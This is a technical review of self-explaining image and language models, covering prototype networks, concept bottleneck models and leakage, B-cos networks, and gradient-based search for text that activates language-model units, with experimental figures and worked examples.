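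With encoders based on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, PIP-Net classified 84.3 percent of the birds correctly. It kept 495 prototypes, of which about ten were relevant to a typical photograph and four to the predicted species. Nauta and colleagues report 79.2 percent for ProtoPNet, but with an older encoder, so the design alone may not explain the difference. On a more varied set of 158 classes, they report 85 percent for PIP-Net and 91 percent for an ordinary ConvNeXt. The simple sum also limits PIP-Net, which can detect whether a part is present but cannot count how often it appears.

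To check whether a prototype stands for one thing, Nauta and colleagues took the ten test photographs that matched it best and calculated how often the matching patches contained the same part of the bird. This purity was 0.93 for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt and 0.65 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's prototypes are more consistent than ProtoPNet's with either encoder, although replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt raised purity more than replacing ProtoPNet with PIP-Net did. High purity doesn't prove that the part causes the response, because a prototype whose patches all contain a beak might be responding to the sky behind it.

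### Similar vectors from dissimilar pictures

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, gives three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, but the third depends on what the encoder has learned.

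Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the explanation works only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Their experiments with a bird's stomach and with compressed photographs, described earlier, show that the network can score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar. In the stomach experiment, they searched for noise that lowers a prototype's similarity at its original position and raises it somewhere else, without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and counted a success if at least one prototype moved to the wrong place. They succeeded 99.5 percent of the time with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0 percent with ResNet-34.

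Training on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent. Most users will never encounter noise designed to mislead them, so the experiment is useful mainly as evidence that the encoder can place very different image parts close together.

The compression experiment is more worrying because the same problem could arise unintentionally whenever photographs of different classes come from different sources. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2 percent when the test photographs of the affected species were compressed like the training photographs, and 44.8 percent when they were not. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the affected half of the species must have dropped by roughly 70 percentage points. The best-matching prototypes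 also changed, so the similarities did not merely shrink together.

Compressing a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species, largely solved the problem. Accuracy was 74.7 percent on the compressed test pictures and 76.3 percent on the originals, and the similarities became much more stable. But researchers can apply this remedy only if they know about the compression. PIP-Net's training on altered pictures has the same limit, because the encoder learns to ignore only the kinds of alteration that someone chose.

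*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) aims to explain what each learned prototype responds to by measuring how changes in properties such as colour affect the match. Suppose a red wing has a similarity of 4 to its prototype, and this falls to 1 when the picture loses its colour but only to 3.8 when its contrast changes. The user then learns that the match depends mostly on colour, which seeing the two image patches side by side could not show. A separate procedure produces this explanation after training, so the self-explaining model now has a post-hoc explanation too, and it can cover only the properties that someone thought to test.

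### What lies outside the highlighted box

ProtoPNet also marks where in the photograph it found each part. The program enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, smoothing between positions, so that each position covers about 32 by 32 pixels. It then draws a box around the highest 5 percent of values. The box is a post-hoc addition because the class scores do not depend on it. Placing it this way relies on the assumption that a patch contains information only from the pixels under it.

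In a deep convolutional network this is often false, because each layer combines neighbouring positions, so a patch in a late layer can depend on a large part of the image. Suppose a patch consists of a single number, $0.2h + 0.8w$, where $h$ is 1 if there is a hull at that position and $w$ is 1 if there is water around it. A prototype from a photograph of a boat at sea has the value 1. A boat on land gives a patch value of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.9 to the prototype (again with $\epsilon$ at 0.0001). Open water gives a value of 0.8 and a similarity of 3.3. The box in the training photograph surrounds the hull, but most of the match comes from water outside the box.

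Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters in trained networks. For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the best-matching prototype and changed only the pixels outside its box, searching in 40 small steps for the change that lowered the similarity most. If the box contained everything relevant, the similarity would stay the same. They then compared the box $b$ and the similarity $g$ before the change with $\bar b$ and $\bar g$ after it:

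$$\mathrm{PLC} = 1 - \frac{\lvert b \cap \bar b \rvert}{\lvert b \cup \bar b \rvert}, \qquad \mathrm{PAC} = \frac{g - \bar g}{g},$$

averaged over all photographs. If a box 60 pixels wide and 60 high moves 30 pixels sideways, the location change (PLC) is 0.67. If the similarity falls from 4 to 1, the activation change (PAC) is 0.75. In one of their illustrated examples, the similarity did fall by 75 percent although nothing inside the box had changed. Sacha and colleagues also counted how many prototypes of other species overtook the original one, and how much accuracy fell.

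They tested four networks, and ProtoPNet was the most affected on every measure except the location change. TesNet, which projects patches onto prototypes instead of measuring distances, was the least affected. It stayed about as robust when they removed its special training terms, so they attribute the advantage to the projection. These are worst-case figures because a search chose the background changes. The results show that pixels outside the box can control the match, but ordinary backgrounds may have a much smaller effect.

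One remedy is an architecture that ties features more closely to locations. ProtoPNet and TesNet both did better with a VGG-16 encoder, probably because each of its patches depends on a smaller area of the image. PIP-Net enlarges the grid to 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 positions, which allows finer localisation but does not guarantee that each patch depends only on its own region. ProtoPool, another successor of ProtoPNet, subtracts the average similarity over all positions from the highest one. A prototype that matches every position equally then scores zero, but a patch in one place can still contain information from elsewhere.

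Sacha and colleagues change the training instead. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area blacked out, and the training objective penalises differences between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training pictures. All four networks became less misaligned, ProtoPNet improving most in relative terms, and their accuracy fell less when the image was changed outside the highlighted area. The second pass lengthened training by about 40 percent.

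One can also change how the patch is drawn without changing the network. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) uses Prototypical Relevance Propagation, a method by Gautam and colleagues that passes the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. The method accounts for how the encoder produced the patch, so it can mark water outside the old box. But it is still post-hoc, and a user has to trust both the network and the method that traces its similarities back to the image.

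### Comparing prototype networks on equal terms

The inventors of most designs chose the measures used to evaluate them. Schlinge and colleagues applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, each with the same ResNet-50 encoder and a 7-by-7 grid. They tested the models on images of birds, cars and animals in unfamiliar surroundings, and on a task in which each animal has several labels. They also tested ProtoPNet after pruning. In this step, Chen and colleagues remove prototypes whose closest training patches come from several classes, because such prototypes usually show background.

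The results for birds are averages over four training runs. A prototype counts as active in the table if its similarity exceeds a tenth of the highest similarity in the photograph.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 | 1,892 | 1,262 | 0.19 |
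| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 | 0 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four datasets, so restricting it to positive weights did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. Its 68 active prototypes are not directly comparable with the ten that Nauta and colleagues reported, because the 68 include prototypes with no weight in the final layer. Schlinge and colleagues expected lower accuracy than in the original studies because they changed the training, and the smaller grid may have disadvantaged PIP-Net.

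They take the lower accuracy after pruning as a sign that the removed background prototypes mattered to ProtoPNet's decisions. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference of 1.1 percentage points is smaller than the variation between runs, and the pruned network was slightly more accurate on the animals in unfamiliar surroundings. The negative weights are a clearer problem. ProtoPNet's training is supposed to discourage them, yet the network learned one for every four positive weights on birds, and almost as many negative as positive weights on the task with several labels.

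ProtoPNet's best-matching prototypes for a photograph often responded to nearby or overlapping places, while PIP-Net's were almost perfectly separated. Schlinge and colleagues also slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colours, added noise, and blurred and compressed the photographs, all at once. PIP-Net's matches moved and weakened least, as expected from its training. The order of its best-matching prototypes still fluctuated, probably because their scores were nearly equal, so a user who sees only the first few might get different explanations for two almost identical photographs.

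When Schlinge and colleagues compared the highlighted pixels with outlines of the birds, however, ProtoPNet's highlights covered less background than PIP-Net's, and ProtoPool's covered the most. They suggest that networks using the same prototype for several species tend to learn backgrounds, because many species appear against similar ones. A prototype for foliage can be a poor reason for naming a bird even if it is stable, distinct from all others and easy to recognise.

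## Named concepts and exact weighted sums inside the network

Prototypes have no names, so a person has to look at their image patches and guess what the patches have in common. In concept bottleneck models, people choose the named concepts before training. They label each training example with its concepts as well as the correct answer, and the network has to predict the concepts first and then compute the answer from them alone.

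### Predicting the concepts first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) turns an ordinary network into such a model by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept and adding a term to the objective that trains each unit to predict its concept. In one application, the input $x$ is a knee x-ray, the concepts $c$ include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer $y$ is a grade for arthritis severity. An encoder $g$ predicts the concepts, and a much smaller function $f$ computes the grade from these predictions, so the output is $f(g(x))$.

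Training uses two losses. The task loss $L_Y$ compares the predicted answer with the correct one, and the concept loss $L_C$ compares each predicted concept with its label. Koh and colleagues tried three ways of using them. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict concepts from images and $f$ learns to predict answers from the true concept labels, and the two meet only when the model is in use. Sequential training also begins with $g$, but then trains $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts, so $f$ can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize

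$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ at zero, the model is an ordinary network and nothing connects the units of its bottleneck with the concepts.

The knee data were 36,369 x-rays with ten concepts each. A second task used the 200 bird species from the ProtoPNet experiments, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee error in the table is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

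| Model | Knee error | Birds misclassified (%) | Bird attributes wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knees. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. An ordinary network does not output attributes, so its last figure comes from a linear probe that Koh and colleagues trained afterwards on its activations. If one knows in advance which concepts a user will ask about, training the network on them seems to work better than looking for them later.

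The main attraction is that a user can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, independent training did best because its $f$ had learned from true labels. But a joint model for knees with $\lambda$ at only 0.01 became slightly worse when given the true concepts. The bird results are optimistic, since the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same attributes.

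In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto photographs of one type of place for training, then shuffled these backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 percent. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against several backgrounds during training and the background is less useful for predicting it. The bottleneck models' error rate of nearly one half means that the background still had a large influence on their predictions.

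### How a concept can carry the class

Suppose a model has to tell boats from ships and its only concept is "hull". Both have a hull, so the true value of the concept is always 1 and is useless for the task. But the encoder outputs a probability, and it could output 0.81 for every boat and 0.82 for every ship. The function $f$ could then compute

$$S_{\text{ship}} - S_{\text{boat}} = 1000\,(\hat c - 0.815),$$

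which is −5 for boats and 5 for ships and gives the correct class a probability of 0.993. A user who reads "hull: 0.81" would see nothing wrong, and would believe that the model had recognised a boat by its hull.

The concept loss barely penalizes this. Using the two different values instead of outputting 0.82 for everything raises the average concept loss from 0.198 to 0.205, but lowers the task loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.007. In this example, $\lambda$ would have to be about 112 before the increase in concept loss outweighed the drop in task loss, whereas Koh and colleagues used 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. Even with a larger $\lambda$, the encoder could use a smaller difference and $f$ a larger multiplier.

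Correcting a concept's value can now also produce a wrong answer. If a user sees a photograph of a boat and changes "hull" from 0.81 to 1, the difference between the scores rises to 185 and the model answers "ship".

Researchers call this leakage, because the variable carries information that its name does not describe. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found it in the knee task by training models with only the tenth of the ten concepts. A predictor given only the true value of that concept had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model with the same concept had an error of 0.44, nearly as low as its 0.42 with all ten, so its one concept variable must have carried a lot of other information about the knee. The errors were 0.75 with sequential training and 0.79 with independent training, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that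 independent training might be the only safe choice.

They also made saliency maps to see which pixels each bird concept depended on. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in the independently trained model. They concede that saliency methods may be unsuited to this purpose. But the maps could also arise because the bird labels give all members of a species the same attributes. An encoder could therefore recognise the species from the whole bird, output the matching attributes, and score perfectly on the concept loss without using the pixels that show the leg.

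Separate training did not prevent leakage in an experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed, and its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both are false for every remaining image, so their true values cannot help to decide whether a digit is odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues first trained the encoder without any information about this task, then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69 percent of the time instead of the expected 50. It could use the probability of "is a 4" because this depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, which varies from digit to digit even if no digit is a 4.

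Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. A bottleneck model received concept labels for only two of the numbers. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer; otherwise, it depends on the third. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is therefore 0.875. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, and here a quarter of the pairs are ties. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, which is possible only if its two concept variables also conveyed the sign of the third number.

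Mahinpei and colleagues added an extra unit without a label to capture the missing information, but it did not reliably represent the third number and sometimes contained information about the labelled ones. Forcing the concept variables to be uncorrelated did not help either, because one variable can still determine another that is uncorrelated with it. For example, if $a$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then $a^2$ is uncorrelated with $a$ but completely determined by it.

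### Measuring and reducing leakage

More recent work measures leakage with mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the boat example, the true value of "hull" has no mutual information with the class, while its predicted value has one bit if boats and ships are equally common. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define leakage as this kind of excess in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They call it concepts-task leakage when the extra information is about the answer and interconcept leakage when it is about other concepts. They report that their leakage scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. They trace leakage to weak concept supervision, missing concepts, concept variables that can hold too much information, and a function $f$ of the wrong form.

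Missing concepts are the cause most likely to matter in medicine. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model could learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

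High concept accuracy does not rule this out, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) stresses. In its example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer. The values 0.81 and 0.82 both become 1, and the signal in their difference disappears. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, the correct level, on two artificial tasks whose concepts contain no information about the answer. Parisini and colleagues state that a model with rounded concepts and independent training has no leakage by definition. Independent training matters because rounded predictions can still be wrong more often for one class than another, and an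 $f$ trained on them could learn to exploit this. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can describe simple images surprisingly well. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as whether a barely visible bone spur is present.

Other remedies leave the concepts continuous and change the objective. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a small predictor that has to reconstruct each concept's internal representation from the concept's true value alone. If it succeeds, the representation contains no other information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises task leakage directly. This reduced measured task leakage by less than a third, from 0.208 to 0.145. Interconcept leakage also fell, although the penalty did not target it.

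However, a low score is not enough to show that a bottleneck works. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the scores defined by Parisini and colleagues for four designs. A standard concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052, and a design that represents each concept by a whole vector had 0.098. A design called ECBM had the lowest value, 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, but the explanation does not depend on their exact values. The score also has to be estimated from data, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of estimator affects how stable their own measure is.

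Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the view that leakage should be eliminated. He argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model restricted to an incomplete list must be inaccurate. For example, a model without "scales" on its list will struggle to recognise reptiles. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still improves when someone supplies true concepts, and he proposes training models to give the right answer when all their concepts have been corrected. He also argues that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely define the term.

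This is a good argument about usefulness, and it would rule out the boat model, which fails as soon as someone corrects its concept, but it is less convincing about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. But a model without leakage bases its answer on the listed concepts and is wrong when they are insufficient, whereas a leaky model may be right for one reason while its explanation gives another. It would be more honest to put the additional information in a separate channel and show how much it contributes, as Madsen and colleagues do in a language model. However, Koh and colleagues note that users can no longer cleanly correct a single concept if the side channel may also contain information about it.

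Leakage illustrates a general problem with training for interpretability. The designer hopes that a number will mean what its label says, but the concept loss measures only how closely the number matches the label. Training can therefore reach a low loss without giving the number its intended meaning. ProtoPNet had the same problem when the distances to its bird prototypes came to depend on traces of image compression.

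Weights can also fail to match the meanings of their words in methods that need no labels for individual pictures. These methods start from a network trained on pictures and captions, which places images and words in the same latent space, and approximate an image's vector by a weighted sum of a few word vectors. The sum only has to be accurate and use few words. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* that such a method can classify a cat correctly and still list "vehicle" among its concepts. Their method chooses concepts along one path of a hierarchy, such as animal, mammal and cat, and the chosen concepts matched the correct ones better. This prevents absurd combinations, but does not guarantee that each weight reflects what its word means.

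### Coefficients that change with the input

Other researchers design the network so that its output is an exact weighted sum for every input, without naming its internal variables in advance. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do this with features $h_i(x)$ and coefficients $\theta_i(x)$, but the form alone guarantees little. Suppose a network outputs 6 for an image and two features have the values 1 and 2. Coefficients of 3 and 1.5 give the right total, but so do 6 and 0, or 0 and 3. All three explanations are exact, but each divides responsibility for the output differently between the two features.

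The stability term in their objective therefore ties the coefficients to the local slopes of the output:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\rVert .$$

Here $\nabla_x f$ contains the slopes of the output with respect to the input, and $J_h$ contains the slopes of the features. The term is zero if the output changes exactly as it would with fixed coefficients. For example, with a single input, $h(x) = x$ and $\theta(x) = x$ give $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3, but the output rises at a rate of 6, so the term is 3. If the coefficient were fixed at 3, the output would rise at a rate of 3 and the term would be zero.

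A further term trains the features so that a decoder can reconstruct the input from them, with only a few features active at a time, but nothing in the objective gives the features names. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the user the training images that activate each feature most, and mention that activation maximization could also synthesise an image for each. Understanding such a model's explanation can thus require activation maximization, the method that self-explaining models were supposed to replace.

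The stability term reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.1 percent without it and 98.7 percent at the strongest setting. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the network reached 78.6 percent, which was normal for a network of its size. Its explanations changed much less between similar inputs than those of the post-hoc methods tested, though the network had been trained for this.

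Stable features are not necessarily the ones an expert would use. Koh and colleagues trained a self-explaining network on the knee x-rays and tested how well a linear probe could recover the ten medical concepts from it. The average error was 0.676, almost the same as an ordinary network's 0.680. The concept bottleneck models had errors of 0.53 to 0.54.

### Weights that line up with the image

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, obtain an exact weighted sum of the pixels themselves by changing what each unit computes. The weighted sum in an ordinary unit equals $\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert \cos(x, w)$, where $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and raises the size of the cosine to a power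 $B$:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \lVert x \rVert \; \lvert \cos(x, \hat w) \rvert^{B} \; \operatorname{sgn}\big(\cos(x, \hat w)\big).$$

The last factor restores the sign. For an input of length 10, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 9 if $B$ is 1 and 8.1 if $B$ is 2, while a cosine of 0.5 gives 5 and 2.5. A higher $B$ therefore penalises poorly aligned weights much more than well aligned ones. No unit can output more than the length of its input.

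The same formula can be read as an ordinary weighted sum, $\hat w^\top x$, multiplied by $\lvert\cos(x, \hat w)\rvert^{B-1}$. For a given image, this multiplier is just a number, so each layer acts as a matrix $\tilde W_j$. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives one matrix for the entire network:

$$f(x) = W(x)\, x, \qquad W(x) = \tilde W_L \cdots \tilde W_2 \tilde W_1 .$$

The row of $W(x)$ for "boat" contains one weight for every pixel value. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value and adding the products gives the exact boat score. A user can also view the row as a picture.

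Training makes these pictures resemble objects. It can raise an ordinary unit's output by increasing the unit's weights, but it can raise a B-cos unit's output only by turning the weights towards the input. A high boat score therefore requires the units in every layer to align with patterns in photographs of boats. Böhle and colleagues use an objective that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, because this directly rewards a high score for the correct class, whereas the softmax rewards only a lead over the other classes.

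They converted four standard networks and trained them on ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | B-cos accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

Longer training brought the B-cos DenseNet-121 to 74.4 percent as well. The extra operations made training and use up to 60 percent slower. A later paper, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), extends the method to transformers and also reports only minor losses in accuracy.

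To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues combined nine photographs of different classes into one grid image and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class score came from the right photograph. The B-cos explanations were close to perfect and better than every post-hoc method the researchers applied to the same networks. The test shows that the explanations find the right photograph, but not whether the network used, for example, the boat or the water in it. The researchers chose photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence, so the explanations might do worse on harder cases.

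Their experiment with different values of $B$ on CIFAR-10 is more informative. As $B$ rose from 1 to 2.5, the explanations located the right picture in the grid much better and looked more like the objects, while accuracy fell from 93.5 to 92.4 percent. The weighted sum is exact for every $B$, including 1, where the units are linear apart from the scaling of their weights. The improvement therefore came from the alignment, not from exactness.

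### Why an exact sum can still mislead

Ordinary networks provide exact sums too. Consider a small network with two inputs,

$$f(a, b) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(a - b) + \mathrm{relu}(b),$$

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. At $(3, 1)$ both parts are active and the output is $2a - b = 5$. At $(1, 3)$ the first part is zero and the output is $b = 3$. Both formulas are exact, but $b$ counts against the output in one and in its favour in the other. The change can be abrupt. The coefficients are 2 and −1 at $(2.01, 2)$ and 0 and 1 at $(2, 2.01)$, although the outputs are 2.02 and 2.01.

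Large networks with ReLU units work the same way, with a separate linear formula for each combination of active units. Böhle and colleagues note that these formulas are accurate but usually mean little to a person and do poorly on measures of interpretability. Listing all the formulas would not help, because a deep network can have too many to read.

The stability term of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola does not exclude this network. If we use $a$ and $b$ themselves as the features, the coefficients equal the slopes of the output wherever the slopes exist, so the term is zero at $(3, 1)$, at $(1, 3)$ and almost everywhere else. The term measures a mismatch at single points and does not detect jumps in the coefficients between points. Training may not find such a solution, and the self-explaining networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested did have stable explanations. But stability has to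 be measured, because a low value of the term does not guarantee it.

An exact sum can also lead to a wrong prediction about an intervention. At $(1, 3)$ the explanation attributes the whole output of 3 to $b$ and nothing to $a$. A user would expect setting $b$ to zero to give an output of 0, but the network outputs 2, because the formula changes and now depends on $a$. B-cos networks have the same weakness in a milder form. For example, a unit with $B = 2$ and weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ outputs 5 for the input $(3, 4)$, which is perfectly aligned with the weights. The two input values contribute 1.8 and 3.2. If we set the first value to zero, the explanation predicts an output of 3.2, but the actual output is 2.56, because the remaining input is less well aligned with the weights.

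An exact sum correctly divides up the output for one input, but it doesn't by itself show what the output would be for another input, even when the only difference is that one part has been removed. Linear classifiers are easy to understand because the same coefficients apply to every image, which isn't true of more powerful models.

### Ordinary classifiers as self-explaining models

Exactness alone does not make an image classifier explain itself, since most image classifiers already have it. In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that an ordinary convolutional classifier fits a common formal definition of a self-explaining model. Under that definition, a network compares the encoder's output with prototypes and turns the similarities into class scores with a simple operation.

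The proof takes one line. The last steps of such a classifier average the encoder's vectors $h_r$ over all $R$ positions in the image and multiply the average by a weight vector $c_j$ for each class. The order of these steps does not matter:

$$\Big( \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r \Big) \cdot c_j = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \big( h_r \cdot c_j \big).$$

If the vectors at two positions are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ and the class weights are $(1, 1)$, the average vector is $(2, 1)$ and the score is 3. Scoring the positions separately gives 4 and 2, which also average 3. Without changing the network, we can therefore call $c_j$ a prototype, $h_r \cdot c_j$ its similarity to one part of the image, and the class score the average similarity.

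Boubekki and Clemmensen then found that these built-in prototypes represent the data poorly. On three image collections, the cosine between a class's weight vector and the encoded images of that class was only about 0.5, an angle of roughly 60 degrees. Training requires the weight vector to separate its class from the others, which it can do without pointing at the middle of the class. Each class also has only one weight vector, which cannot show the variety within the class.

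They replaced the weight vectors with cluster centres, found by running k-means on the encoded training images of each class. With one centre per class, the cosines rose to between 0.79 and 0.93. With five centres per class, accuracy on the birds was 78.6 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for the original classifier. They did not change the encoder, so better prototypes did not require training it differently.

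Boubekki and Clemmensen's theorem supports the conclusion that this definition is too weak to distinguish models people can understand from those they can't. They draw a broader conclusion, that convolutional networks are not inherently black boxes. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also required the features to be few and interpretable, and the proof does not show that the encoder's output meets that condition. Cluster centres describe where images lie in the latent space but not how the encoder placed them there. To look further into the encoder, Boubekki and Clemmensen also built prototypes from the combined activations of its last three blocks of layers. The resulting maps were more detailed, but predictions from these prototypes were right for only 52.8 percent of the birds.

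## Both approaches in language models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through many layers. It then multiplies the final vector by a weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives a score for every token that could come next. A classifier computes its class scores in the same way, so both approaches carry over in principle, with each token as a class and often 100,000 or more classes. But text is harder to search than images, and a model that can write about anything needs far more concepts than a list of bird attributes provides.

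### Searching for text that activates a unit

The search for an image makes many small changes in the direction of the gradient. Tokens can't be changed this way because there is no token partway between "boat" and "ship". Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by adjusting the embeddings, which can change gradually, and then replacing each result with the nearest real token. This replacement can greatly reduce the activation. Suppose an embedding were a single number, with "cat" at 0, "boat" at 1 and "ship" at 3. Suppose also that a unit's activation were 0.2 for "cat" and "boat", 3 for "ship", and 4 at 0.5, halfway between "cat" and "boat". A search starting near 0 would end at 0.5, and replacing that result with either neighbouring token would reduce the activation to 0.2, although "ship" would have given 3.

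Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search among real tokens only. They start from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for finding prompts that make a model produce forbidden content. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the activation $f$ with respect to the embedding $e$ at one position in the text. If $e_v$ is the embedding of another token, the estimated effect of swapping it in is

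$$\hat\Delta_v = (e_v - e)^\top \nabla_e f .$$

With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2), the current token at (1, 1) and a candidate at (3, 0), the estimated change in activation is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.2. One backward pass gives such an estimate for every vocabulary entry at every position. The estimate treats the activation as changing linearly, even over the long jump from one token to another, so the program uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on some of the shortlisted swaps and keeps those that work best.

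Searching for the highest activation alone produces gibberish, much as the bare image search produces noise. Thompson and colleagues therefore add a prior, which is the language model's own estimate of how probable the text is:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_i \log P(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i).$$

They found no reliable way to choose $\lambda$ in advance, so their program improves eight 12-token prompts at once, each for its own value of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, it makes 32 variants of every prompt and selects the best of all the variants for each $\lambda$. Results for one unit of Pythia-12B, an open language model, show the trade-off. A readable prompt that ends in "so for example" gives the unit an activation of 7.34 and has a cross-entropy of 3.48. A nearly unreadable prompt raises the activation to 10.16 but has a cross-entropy of 8.16.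 The nearly unreadable prompt scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.1 (9.34 against 6.99), but the readable one scores higher when $\lambda$ is 1 (3.86 against 2.00).

The prompts suggest that this unit detects phrases that introduce examples. It responds to "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and most strongly to combinations that hardly anyone would write, such as "ie for example". A scan of 500 million tokens of ordinary text did not find such combinations. At similar fluency, the search also reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the scan.

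However, the result depends heavily on the random starting prompt, and the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs. Calling it an "example" unit is accurate only above an activation of about 5, because many unrelated prompts produce lower activations. The highest-scoring texts don't show this, which is the weakness that Geirhos and colleagues proved for images. For a unit in an earlier layer, Thompson and colleagues couldn't find a clear meaning even in the prompts that activated it most. They also tried random directions in the space of activations. For these, the search easily beat a scan of 100 million tokens when it could use any text, but did slightly worse when limited to text about as natural as the training data.

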